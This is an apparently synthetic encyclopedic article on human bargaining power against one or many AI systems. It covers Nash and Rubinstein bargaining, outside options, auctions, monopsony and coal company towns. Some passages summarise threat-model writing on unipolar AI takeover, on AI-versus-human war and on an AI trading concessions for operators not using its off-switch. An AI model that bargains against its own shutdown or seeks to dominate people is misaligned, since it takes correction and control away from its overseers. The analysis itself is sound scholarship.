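# Human bargaining power against one AI counterpart or many competing AI systems

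## What humans and AI systems would bargain over

Human–AI bargaining is the process by which people and AI systems agree on terms when each controls something the other wants. Researchers study it using bargaining theory, labour economics and work on the risks of advanced AI. A recurring question is whether people get better terms when several AI systems compete for what people have, or when people face a single system that they can hold to a deal.

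In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits and diplomacy. The parties don't even have to talk. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) requires only that the two sides can have different preferences, that each can affect how the other fares, and that the split of resources depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. Mohseni makes no claim about what goes on inside an AI system, which only has to behave reliably as if it had goals.

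The counterpart in such a bargain is an AI system, or a set of copies acting as one, that can make a deal with humans and keep or break it.

### What people have to sell

Labour is the clearest example, and a small market for it already exists. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that an AI agent named Luna hired two full-time workers at a San Francisco shop belonging to Andon Labs, a company that sets AI agents to run real businesses. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, described how Anthropic's model Claude dismissed an employee while managing the staff of a San Francisco store.

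On the website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, AI agents search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, book them, and pay them through an escrow account when the job is done. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that the jobs include walking dogs and describing the taste of food, and that hundreds of thousands of people are available for hire. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 open listings on 20 February. This understates demand because one listing can be for many workers, but the market still seems to have far more sellers than buyers.

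Humans could also offer legitimacy, through acts that count only because a human performs them, such as a vote, a signature or lawful consent. Delaware, the US state whose law governs many large American companies, requires company directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). An AI system that wanted to direct a Delaware company would therefore need a human willing to sit on the board. On a smaller scale, Andon Labs signed the three-year lease for Luna's shop and then handed the premises to the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Better robots would not make this kind of human input less valuable, but a change in the law would, as would an AI system's ability to ignore the law.

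Cooperation includes access, information and the decision not to resist. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. An AI system with long-term plans gains if its operators agree not to use the switch, and the operators could ask for something in return. Goldstein points out that this is also a bargain over future power. Unlike a worker, who can sell another day's labour tomorrow, operators who give up the switch have less to withhold next time.

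### A small example with numbers

Suppose an AI system needs someone to maintain the cooling pumps at a data centre. The work is worth 100 a day to the system if a human technician does it, and 40 after costs if a clumsy robot does. Without the job, the technician would earn 20 a day from odd jobs.

The 40 and the 20 are the disagreement points, meaning what each side gets without a deal. They add up to 60, while the deal produces 100, so the surplus, the extra value the deal creates, is 40. Any wage between 20 and 60 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and they bargain over where in that range the wage falls.

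The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. Here, the wage *w* that maximises (*w* − 20)(60 − *w*) is 40, which splits the surplus evenly. Mohseni uses a weighted version, in which a party's weight represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. If the AI system has nine-tenths of the weight, the wage drops to 24.

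Now suppose a second AI system offers the technician 50. That offer is an outside option, which is what a party gets by leaving the talks and dealing with someone else. The technician's disagreement point is still 20, because the technician would do odd jobs if nobody made a deal, but the first system can no longer hire the technician for 24.

A market with one buyer is a monopsony, and a market with one seller is a monopoly. If the AI system is the only buyer and many equally good technicians apply, they can undercut one another until the wage nears 20. Mohseni similarly proves that when an AI system can buy the same input from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the system needs the input. If the technicians bargain through one union, they become the monopoly seller and can push the wage towards 60. An AI system can also be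 a monopolist, for instance as the only supplier of a medicine, and a worker might face the same system as both the only employer and the only shop.

Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from the no-interaction baseline, which is each side's situation had the two never met. Bargaining protects only the disagreement point. Suppose the technician earned 30 a day before AI systems existed, and that odd jobs now pay only 20 because AI systems have bid up the price of land and energy. A wage of 24 beats the technician's disagreement point of 20, and both sides accept it freely, but the technician is still worse off than before AI.

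### Who is on the other side

Luna chose its two workers, but their contract is with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protection. In a wage dispute, they would sue the company, and its owners would bear the loss. This is an example of an AI system acting for a firm or state. Mohseni observes that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. The question is then how much those people care about everyone else.

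In the second case, an AI system has its own aims, bargains for computing power or freedom of action to pursue them, and keeps what it wins. Shame, shareholder pressure and the threat of prison can influence an employer because they work through people, so they may not influence such a system.

Real systems may fall between the two. Arbel and colleagues argue that present AI agents already pursue goals that differ somewhat from those of their makers and users, because these goals come from training, instructions and accumulated memory that no human fully controls. For any AI action, they ask which human is behind it and which AI agent, with which goals, performed it. Naming a company may answer the first question but not the second.

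One company can supply many agents with different tasks and memories, and models from several companies can behave as a single agent, so the number of companies developing AI can differ from the number of counterparts. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose Claude app, asked to speed up the internet connection, creates seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a rival company's model, and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. One of these systems commits a crime. It is unclear whether the eighteen Claudes are one actor or eighteen, and whether the rival's model counts separately if it worked in concert with them. For someone seeking a job, the useful test is whether a refusal from one system leaves any real chance of a different answer from the next, so eighteen copies that all decide alike count as one buyer.

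### Rivals, or one partner who can be held to account

Intuitions conflict on whether humans would have more bargaining power against one AI system or many. Labour markets suggest many, because if several AI systems want the same technician, they bid against each other and the wage rises. Contracts and long partnerships suggest one, because a single lasting counterpart has a single record, and humans can concentrate their monitoring and threats on it. It also cannot claim that a competitor forced it to cut costs.

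Both have roots in an older debate about whether one powerful AI system or several will shape the future. A chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers what he called multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. He did not expect rivalry alone to protect workers. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, he expected human wages to fall to about the price of a machine that could do the same job if cheap substitutes for people arrived quickly, regulation was light and property rights were strong. In the pump example, if a robot could do the job well enough to make the work worth 95, no AI system would pay a technician more than 5, whether or not it had rivals.

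The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about having many AI systems. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, they ask how likely it is that one superintelligence will dominate (a unipolar outcome), given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI system exists. On their account, the first such system wins outright if it can prepare an attack before a second system has come into being and prepared a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second system starts 15 days after the first, its defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If it starts 60 days after, the first system wins.

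Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several AI systems to a unipolar world, where one system is in charge. In their thought experiment, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. In a unipolar world, there is therefore a 90 per cent chance that the system in charge does not share them. In a large population of systems, about a tenth will almost certainly share those values, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge that humanity is more likely to survive there.

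The arithmetic alone does not settle whether people are safer with many systems than with one. The expected share of friendly systems is 10 per cent either way, so the argument for many systems needs a friendly minority to protect people much better than its share of power would suggest. If one powerful advocate is enough, having ten independent systems instead of one raises the chance of safety from 10 per cent to about 65 per cent. If safety takes a friendly majority, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. These figures assume that each system's friendliness is independent of the others', so copies of one model count as a single system however many are running.

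The other argument is more about bargaining, since it holds even if most of the systems are indifferent to people. Small states gain influence by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same among competing AI systems, provided the systems do not ally against them. Two evenly matched rivals might each offer concessions in return for human help that a single dominant system would not need. But the rivals could also fight, and humanity could be a "civilian casualty" of the conflict.

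Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a single gamble on one system could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough. Advocates of a unipolar world emphasize this point and envision one system under a central authority that keeps order. But order among AI systems doesn't ensure that promises to humans are kept, and the case for one accountable counterpart depends on those promises. Millidge (2026), who frames the choice in religious terms in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a world of many systems is more likely, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He holds that a world with one system would need its alignment to be perfect on the first attempt.

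### When an AI system would bargain at all

Human bargaining power depends on the AI system having a reason to make a deal. Unless it cares about people for their own sake, it has a reason only while a deal is worth more to it than either taking what it wants or going without.

If the AI system in the technician example could compel the work at a cost of 30 a day in guards, sabotage and retaliation, it would pay a wage of at most 30, because compulsion would leave it with 70. The technician would get nothing under compulsion and so would gain from any wage above zero. The range of possible wages would move from 20–60 to 0–30. An even split would give 15, less than the technician used to earn from odd jobs, even if the AI system never compelled anyone.

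Goldstein applies the same reasoning to war. In his example, two sides dispute resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning them by force, and fighting destroys a fifth of them. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4. Such splits exist because peace saves the 0.2 that fighting would destroy. If the AI instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning and fighting destroys only 1 per cent, humans can hope for between 1 and 2 per cent of the resources. For this reason, Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human power, and remarks that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills.

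Mohseni combines the two kinds of human leverage in one condition. Let θ be the fraction of its output that an AI system could keep without human help, so that 1 − θ measures its dependence on people. Let γ be the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the system's full output. An AI system that does not care about humans will leave them better off than they were before AI only if

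*x* < 1 − θ + γ,

where *x* is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were. Say they need 20 per cent, the system depends on them for 10 per cent of its output, and they could destroy 15 per cent. The right-hand side is 25 per cent and there is room for a deal. If the system's output then grows tenfold while the damage humans can do stays the same size, γ shrinks to 1.5 per cent, the sum to 11.5, and the room is gone.

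Mohseni says he is assuming that AI systems will come to depend less on people, but new tasks for humans might keep appearing. He also grants an objection from those who expect an AI system that doesn't need humans to leave them alone. If it can get everything it wants without touching what people have, they lose nothing when bargaining fails. They do lose if it wants the same land and energy, even without violence, because it can outbid them.

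Mohseni's most useful result for the choice between one counterpart and many is that competition among AI systems raises the human share, but only up to 1 − θ, the systems' dependence on what humans supply. Rival employers can bid the pump technician's pay up from 24 to 60, but no higher, because above that each of them would rather use the robot.

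## How a rival offer changes the terms

Whether a second AI system raises what the first one pays depends on how the parties bargain. The simplest case is two parties with nobody else to deal with.

Suppose a deal between a person and AI system A creates a surplus of 100, and both get nothing without it. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each 50 if both value every unit equally. Nash assumed that the parties are fully rational and "equal in bargaining skill", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), so only their attitudes to risk can make the split uneven. If each extra unit matters less to the person than the one before, so that a share *h* is worth √*h* to them, the product becomes √*h*(100 − *h*), which is largest when the person gets only about 33. Someone who depends on the deal for a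 living has more reason to fear losing it than an AI system that makes thousands of similar deals.

Nash's formula doesn't explain how the parties reach 50. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the process. In his model, the parties take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less to both of them the longer it takes. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a party values a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. At 0.9, a gain of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now.

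Say two parties are splitting 100, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and whoever makes the offer keeps *x*. A party who refuses can make the next offer and keep *x*, which is worth 0.9*x* today. The proposer therefore offers 0.9*x*, so *x* = 100 − 0.9*x*, and *x* is 52.6. The other side accepts 47.4 at once. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if each side ignores threats that the other would not carry out. The small advantage of going first fades as the rounds get shorter. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proposer keeps 50.3. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the time between offers shrinks to zero, whether the pressure to agree comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks collapse.

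Unequal patience has a large effect in this model. If A's discount factor is 0.99 and the person's is 0.9, A takes about 92 when it makes the first offer and about 91 when the person does.

People in laboratories often don't bargain this way. *Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, reviews an experiment in which the theory predicted that first movers would get 91, 60 or 18 per cent of the money, depending on the two players' patience. The average final offers were in the reverse order, and a simple rule of equal payoffs fitted better. But when each round of delay cost a fixed sum, experienced players with the lower cost generally got the lopsided deals that the theory predicts. So a sense of fairness limits some advantages but not others, at least between people.

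### Alternatives that matter and alternatives that don't

The person might also have another option, such as an employer who will pay a fixed 40. Economists modelling wage talks have often used such an option as the disagreement point. The person would then get 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70.

Alternating offers give a different result. The person can get 50 by staying, so a threat to leave for 40 is not credible and the share remains 50. If the alternative pays 70, the person would otherwise leave, so A has to match it and keeps 30. A does not pay 85, because the person's best alternative is 70. Economists call this the outside option principle. An alternative changes the deal only if it beats what the person would get by bargaining without it, and it then becomes the least the person will accept.

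The effect of the 40 depends on when the person can collect it. If it comes in during the dispute, as a striker's earnings from a second job might, each day of holding out costs the person less. The 40 then belongs in the disagreement point, and the person gets 70. The same is true if some outside event might end the talks and leave the person with the 40. A technician who keeps a part-time job during negotiations is therefore in a stronger position than one who could get the same job only by walking out.

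The principle also assumes that nobody can leave without hearing a last offer. Binmore and colleagues contrast this face-to-face bargaining with fast deals over the telephone, in which a party can make an offer, hear it refused and hang up. In the telephone case, theory allows both outcomes in which the other side believes an offer is final and outcomes in which it doesn't. Software agents that strike deals in seconds may be closer to the telephone case.

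Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the rival predictions on people in a laboratory. On the numbers above, the disagreement-point method predicts that an alternative of 40 raises the share from 50 to 70, while the strategic analysis predicts no change. The strategic prediction performed well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, ran a broader experiment that varied the discount factors, the outside options, the chance of sudden termination and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the theory's predictions, partly because players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Still, behaviour tended to differ more where the theory predicted bigger differences.

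People can gain from an alternative that is worth nothing. Zwick and Mak describe a game over $20 in which each round of delay cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. The third time low-cost players opened the bargaining, they ended up with at least $16 in 59 per cent of games. In a version where either player could quit and leave both with nothing, that figure was zero, although the high-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games. The low-cost players seem to have asked for less because quitting was possible. An AI counterpart that works out how much the other side would lose by quitting might not lower its demands.

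### When the alternative is another AI system

A fixed offer of 70 is easy to reason about because nobody has to negotiate it, but a rival AI system will bargain too. Suppose system B could create a surplus of 90 with the same person. If the person leaves A and then bargains with B alone, they split the 90 equally, so the person gets 45. That is less than the 50 A offers, so A can ignore B, even though B values the person almost as highly.

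If A and B bid at the same time, B will go up to nearly 90 before it drops out. A has to pay about 90 to win and keeps about 10. The person's share rises from 50 to about 90, even though the deal is worth the same to each system as before.

Binmore and colleagues' survey includes formal models of both cases, with one seller and two buyers who value the item differently. Under the telephone rule, the seller talks to one buyer at a time and can hang up and call the other, but the price is the same as if the weaker buyer did not exist. When both buyers hear the seller's price and make counter-offers simultaneously, the price comes close to the weaker buyer's full valuation, provided that is at least half the stronger buyer's. So if B could create a surplus of only 45, the person would still get 50 even with simultaneous bidding.

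An exception arises when the two buyers value the item equally and chance decides which of them the seller meets in each round. The seller then gets nearly everything, because a buyer that holds out may lose its turn to an identical rival even if the seller would not have chosen to switch. A person might copy this arrangement by setting in advance when talks will switch from one AI system to the other, as long as both systems believe the person will keep to the schedule.

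B improves the person's terms only if it can deliver what it promises and the surplus it can create stays large. If B pays what it promises only half the time, a bid of 90 is worth 45 to someone who doesn't mind risk, and the person is back to 50. The surplus won't stay large if machines learn to do the person's work.

B needs capacity as well. Two AI systems that are each hiring one technician will bid hard if only one is available, but have no need to if three hundred apply. In one market model in the survey, buyers and sellers meet at random, and newcomers replace those who strike a deal and leave. As the delays between meetings become negligible, the sellers' share of the surplus approaches the number of buyers divided by the total number of buyers and sellers. With 10 AI systems as buyers and 990 workers as sellers, the workers get 1 per cent. If no newcomers arrive, the scarcer side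 gets the whole surplus.

The person has to reach B before committing to A. Someone who has already moved house or retrained for A's work also needs B to cover the cost of switching. B must also bid while A is still bidding, because an offer that would come only after the person has left A corresponds to the 45 in the example.

### Why many rivals can still pay the monopoly wage

Diamond's *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971) showed how a market with many rivals can end up with the same terms as a monopoly. In the version presented in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, any number of firms with the same costs sell an identical product and set their prices simultaneously. Buyers pay a small cost for each price quote.

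The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose ten AI systems each value a day's work at 60, workers have a reservation wage of 20 (the lowest pay at which they prefer working to not working), and finding out what one more system pays takes time and trouble that a worker values at 1. If all ten pay 60, any of them can cut its wage to 59.50 without losing the workers who have already come to it, because they would give up 1 to gain 0.50 by looking elsewhere. All ten can make this cut, and at 59.50 each has the same reason to cut again, until they all pay 20 and no worker looks elsewhere because every system pays the same.

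Adding a hundred more systems does not change the wage. Giving workers a digital assistant that cuts the cost of a quote from 1 to 0.01 doesn't change it either, since any cost above zero leads to the same wage. But if every worker compares at least two wages at once before choosing, a system that pays slightly less than its rival hires nobody, and competition pushes the wage up towards 60.

In the economist Asher Wolinsky's 1986 model, sellers' products differ and some buyers keep searching for one that suits them, which restores some competition. But Whitmeyer (2020), in *Persuasion Produces the (Diamond) Paradox*, found that if firms choose how much to reveal to a visitor about how well the product fits, buyers stop searching and firms earn monopoly profits. If the firms have to advertise their prices, buyers still don't search, but prices fall to cost. Someone choosing between AI systems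 that control what each applicant learns about the job may therefore benefit more from public terms than from having more systems to choose from.

### One more bidder or a better bargainer

People facing a skilled AI negotiator could try to negotiate better or look for another bidder. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) compared these options for someone selling a company, and their result applies to anyone with one thing to sell.

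In their example, rescaled here, a buyer's private valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A seller with complete bargaining power and one such buyer does best by setting a take-it-or-leave-it price of 50. The buyer accepts half the time, so the seller earns 25 on average. A seller with no bargaining power but two such buyers must accept whatever price an open auction brings, and earns 33 on average. The price rises until the buyer with the lower valuation drops out, and that valuation averages 33.

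The proof borrows the idea of marginal revenue from monopoly theory. It gives a buyer with valuation *v* a score of 2*v* − 100. On average, the best negotiation with one buyer earns the larger of that buyer's score and zero, while the auction earns the larger of the two buyers' scores. The second buyer's score varies but averages zero, so replacing the fixed zero with that score can't lower the average earnings. Bulow and Klemperer prove that, in general, a plain auction with one extra bidder earns more than the best possible negotiation without that bidder.

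The proof requires that bidders draw their valuations from the same distribution and that their scores rise with their valuations. If their information is related, the result holds only against a narrower set of selling methods. Every bidder must also be serious, meaning that it values the item at least as much as the seller does. If the second bidder in the example is serious only with probability *p*, the auction earns 33*p* on average, which is less than the negotiator's 25 when *p* is below three-quarters. If the two bidders are copies of one AI system and decide as one, an auction with no minimum price earns nothing.

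Bulow and Klemperer also advise against accepting a better price in exchange for shutting out other bidders. In 1993 the film company Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom, although it knew that a rival, QVC, was interested. Viacom got options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anyone else bought the company. Paramount's board argued that granting these terms had got it a higher price than an open auction would have. QVC sued and won in the Delaware courts. A worker is in much the same position as Paramount's shareholders if an AI system offers them a bonus for not talking to its competitors.

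But entering an auction can be expensive. Bulow and Klemperer note in a later paper that auctions are then inefficient, because bidders can't use earlier bids to decide whether entering is worth the cost. Dealing with one bidder at a time lets them do this, and a seller who can capture enough of the saving earns more that way. The format also matters more when there are few rivals. *A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations* reports an experiment in which buyers either held a sealed auction among sellers or played the sellers off against one another. Prices were statistically indistinguishable with four sellers, but with two, buyers paid more when they haggled. Someone buying a service from one of only two capable AI systems would therefore do better to ask both for sealed offers.

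### Skill, and AI agents at the table

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then had AI agents play from the same starting positions. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing swaps. The researchers compared each group's total gain with the most it could have gained without leaving any player worse off.

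With three colours, people reached 59 per cent of that ceiling and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 62 per cent. The best players were Bayesian agents, programs that revised their estimates of the other players' valuations after every acceptance or refusal. They reached 74 to 80 per cent, depending on the number of colours. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that other players often refused, while GPT-4o made cautious, generous ones that its fellow players usually accepted.

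No group mixed people with machines, so these figures measure how much three similar players gain together, not how much an AI agent would take from a person. The language models date from May 2024, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The results for the Bayesian agents should stay relevant longer because they come from explicit calculation, which a newer AI system could run as a tool.

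In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), some participants bargained with another person and others with a GPT-based agent. In a third condition, the agent's earnings could go to another participant. Pairs divided 100 points over at most three rounds, and each round of delay cut the first proposer's payoff to 60 per cent of its value and the other player's to 40 per cent. Two purely self-interested players would agree immediately on 84 points for the first proposer and 16 for the other.

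People offered less to the AI agent than to other people. They were more willing to accept an unfair offer from the agent if the agent's earnings might benefit someone else. People may therefore bargain harder with an AI system that has its own aims and keeps what it wins than with one that acts for a firm, because they picture a person behind the firm's agent.

Fu and colleagues also review a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices with AI suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers won higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers rather than talk freely. These conditions seem to have weakened the retailers' bargaining position, although a single experiment can't separate their effects.

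A person might send an AI agent to bargain instead, but a weak agent can lose them money. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they would have in an even match, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 per cent of their profit. On a $20,000 car that the buyer values at $21,000 and the dealer at $19,000, 2 per cent of the price is $400, a fifth of the $2,000 surplus. In another case, an agent told to spend $500 on a phone committed its user to paying $900.

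Skill and alternatives also interact. If systems A and B each have nine-tenths of the bargaining weight in one-to-one bargaining, under the weighted version of Nash's solution, the person gets 10 instead of 50 when bargaining with A alone.

| The person's alternative to A | Share against an equal bargainer | Share against a system with nine-tenths of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| A fixed 40 | 50 | 40 |
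| A fixed 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B, faced alone after walking out | 50 (B would pay 45) | 10 (B would pay 9) |
| B, bidding at the same time as A | 90 | 90 |

The worse people are at bargaining, the more a mediocre alternative helps them. The fixed offer of 40 quadruples the share of someone who can't match A at bargaining, but is useless to someone who can. A second AI system doesn't give people this protection if they can approach it only after walking out on A, because it will out-bargain them too.

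## What a single employer can do: monopsony and company towns

In the bargaining models so far, one person negotiates over one job. An employer of thousands usually sets a wage for each kind of work, which people can accept or refuse. When there is no other employer, the wage depends on how many people would leave if it were lower.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of labour supply, *e*, the percentage of its workforce that an employer loses when it cuts wages by 1 per cent. Let *w* be the wage and *M* the marginal revenue product, which is the extra revenue from one more worker. To attract 1 per cent more workers, the employer has to raise the wage by 1/*e* per cent, and it has to pay the increase to everyone it already employs. One more worker therefore costs *w* + *w*/*e*. The employer stops hiring when that cost reaches *M*:

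*w*(1 + 1/*e*) = *M*, so *w* = *M* × *e*/(1 + *e*).

If *e* is 4, workers get 80 per cent of what they bring in. If *e* is 1, they get half. If everyone would leave at the slightest cut, *e* is infinite and pay equals *M*. The gap between *M* and *w* is the markdown. Boal and Ransom's *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* expresses it as a percentage of the wage, which makes it 1/*e*, or 25 per cent when *e* is 4.

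A single buyer also hires fewer people than competing buyers would. Suppose a technician's day is worth 60 to an AI system that is the only employer. One technician will work for 21, another for 22, another for 23, and so on, and the system pays everyone the same. It can hire 20 people at a wage of 40. A twenty-first would cost 41 plus a raise of 1 for each of the other 20. That total of 61 is more than the 60 the technician's day is worth, so the system stops at 20. There *e* is about 2, and the formula gives two-thirds of 60, which is 40.

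If many employers competed, the wage would rise to 60 and 40 technicians would work. Their combined gain over the lowest wages they would accept would be 780, instead of the 190 they gain under the single employer. Of that 590 difference, the single employer keeps 400, and 190 is lost because the work is never done. Rubens estimates a similar loss for late nineteenth-century Illinois coal mining. If employers' bargaining power had been one standard deviation greater, output would have been 21 per cent lower, even though mines would have used more coal-cutting machines.

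A minimum wage can therefore raise both pay and employment. With a floor of 50, the system can't lower anyone's pay by hiring fewer people, so it hires all 30 technicians who will work for that wage. With a floor above 60, it hires nobody. The reasoning also assumes that every technician is paid the same wage. An employer that knew the least each technician would accept could hire all 40 and pay each only that amount.

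The elasticity usually rises with time, because people need a while to find other work. Boal and Ransom cite an estimate that a hospital that cuts pay by 1 per cent loses about 1.3 per cent of its nurses at once and 4 per cent within three years. A hospital that considered only the immediate loss would pay nurses 57 per cent of what they bring in, but one that considers the future is unlikely to pay much less than 90 per cent.

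### American coal towns

Textbooks often illustrate monopsony with the company town, where one firm employed everyone. In coal towns, the firm usually owned the houses and the store too. Boyd's *The Company Town* describes firms that also hired the police, collected the rubbish and dispensed justice. In the early 1920s, 65 to 80 per cent of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns. Their leases lasted only as long as their jobs, and companies usually had to give just five days' notice. Companies evicted strikers, and some kept pedlars and deliveries from independent shops out of town.

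Many companies also issued scrip, a private currency for use in the company store. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, examined store accounts, payrolls and government surveys to see whether scrip and store debt trapped miners. He found that scrip was generally an advance on wages and that miners received cash on payday. In West Virginia in 1908, miners who wanted cash sooner could sell scrip to some saloons and shopkeepers for 65 to 85 per cent of its face value. But according to Boyd's summary of Fishback's later work, most miners had no more than 60 per cent of their pay deducted for scrip, and companies seldom carried debts for longer than two weeks.

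Company stores charged only a little more than independent ones. A government survey in 1922 found that their prices were 4.2 per cent higher in southern West Virginia and 7 per cent higher in Alabama. Fishback argues that miners could shop elsewhere or move to another mine, so a company that overcharged them had to pay more to keep them. During one boom, the mine operator Jairus Collins attracted workers by cutting his store prices "to the bone". Companies that offered unusually good sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 per cent less, which suggests that miners considered pay, prices and living conditions together.

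Miners moved around. Between 1910 and 1923, 16 to 37 per cent of the men the Stonega company transported to its mines left without working, often for other mines. Bet On It's *Unfettered*, a strongly pro-market blog post, quotes a later survey by Fishback that put the number of people leaving coal payrolls in 1921 at about 115 per cent of the average workforce. This was close to the rate in manufacturing, although the figure may include people who lost their jobs. Fishback also points out that miners had a reason to prefer renting, because a miner who bought a house beside an isolated mine would have found it harder to leave, and the company could have used that against him.

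Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, used county records from non-union West Virginia mining between 1897 and 1932 to estimate the wage markdown from how strongly the supply of miners responded to wages in the short and long run. He found little, if any, monopsony power. A mine that cut wages by 1 per cent would have lost at least 2 per cent of its workers in the same year and eventually most of its workforce. Boal and Ransom conclude that employers would have pushed wages down by only about 5 per cent.

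Boal calculates the markdown as a weighted average of the short-run and long-run values of 1/*e*. If these are 0.5 and roughly zero, an employer that gives the short run a weight of one-tenth chooses a markdown of 5 per cent of the wage, while one that gives it a weight of one-half chooses 25 per cent. A more patient employer therefore pays more, because it cares more about the workers it would lose in later years. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, by contrast, the more patient side gets more.

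Boyd's own findings are less favourable to company towns. He calculated that food was up to 15 per cent cheaper in districts where few miners lived in company towns, and that real incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70 per cent higher than in districts where company towns were common. He suggests that miners moved easily within a district but not between districts. Some of the gap may instead be due to the miners' union, which was much stronger in Illinois than in southern West Virginia.

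Boyd and Boal may both be right. Competition between neighbouring mines can bring wages close to what a miner's work is worth in that district, while miners elsewhere earn far more. Some workers were also easier to underpay than others. Boyd (1993), in *The economics of the coal company town*, found that "trackmen", apparently boys and young men, earned less in West Virginia counties where a few companies dominated, but adult miners did not.

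### The United Fruit Company

A coal company had to compete with other mines nearby. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, studied the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower that held about 9 per cent of Costa Rica's land from 1899 to 1984. It was the only employer on that land and required its workers to live on its plantations.

The company had chosen its land carefully, so comparing it with the rest of the country would be misleading. But in 1904 the government settled a dispute with the company by redrawing part of the land's border. The new line roughly followed a river, except where the river would have split existing plots. Elevation, slope and temperature were similar on both sides, and almost nobody had lived in the area before the company came. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten compared nearly 9,000 households within five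 kilometres of this stretch of border, using censuses from 1973 to 2011.

In 1973, households on United Fruit's side of the border were 29 per cent less likely to be poor, judging by their housing, sanitation, education and capacity to consume. By 2011, 27 years after the company left, 44 per cent of the gap remained. When the researchers drew false borders two kilometres to either side of the real one, they found no significant difference across them. Better-off migrants don't explain the result either. *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) uses the 1927 census to show that people who moved to United Fruit areas were less likely to own property or be able to read than people who moved elsewhere.

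The most likely cause is the company's spending on hospitals, roads and schools. Between 1947 and 1963 it spent 23 per cent more per pupil than the government did. According to company reports, it spent this money to reduce turnover. Workers would save a little money and leave, and many could earn good wages in the coffee harvest. Managers wanted families to settle, and a 1925 report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment because the company had to "take an interest in our people" to keep them.

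People did best where coffee offered workers the most, as we would expect if competition from coffee was behind this spending. Where workers' average outside option was one percentage point better in 1973, households were 7 per cent less likely to be poor in 2000 and 2011. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022), the published version of the study, also concludes that the company invested more where workers were more mobile.

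Organized protest achieved much less. The supplement describes a banana workers' union with 104 members in 1952, a strike that collapsed in 1953, and another in 1955 that won minor concessions, mostly on housing. It also reports that Black Costa Ricans, who lived mainly near the Caribbean coast, found it harder to leave because restrictions kept them from moving to the Pacific side. In the 2000 and 2011 censuses, households with no Black members had on average 0.21 fewer unmet basic needs on the company's side of the border, but the difference was only 0.04 for households with a Black member.

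Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten also built a model of the Costa Rican economy, in which the company raised national welfare by 2.9 per cent. If workers had been half as mobile, it would have lowered welfare by 6 per cent. In the model, the company keeps wages low and competes for workers mainly through services. People are better off than they would be under full competition for labour, provided that schools and hospitals also make the area more productive.

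The border study shows only that people did better under United Fruit than people just across the boundary, where no rival banana company offered work. Most of the company's services were for employees and their families, so a worker who quit could lose a child's school place along with the wage.

### When employers agree not to compete

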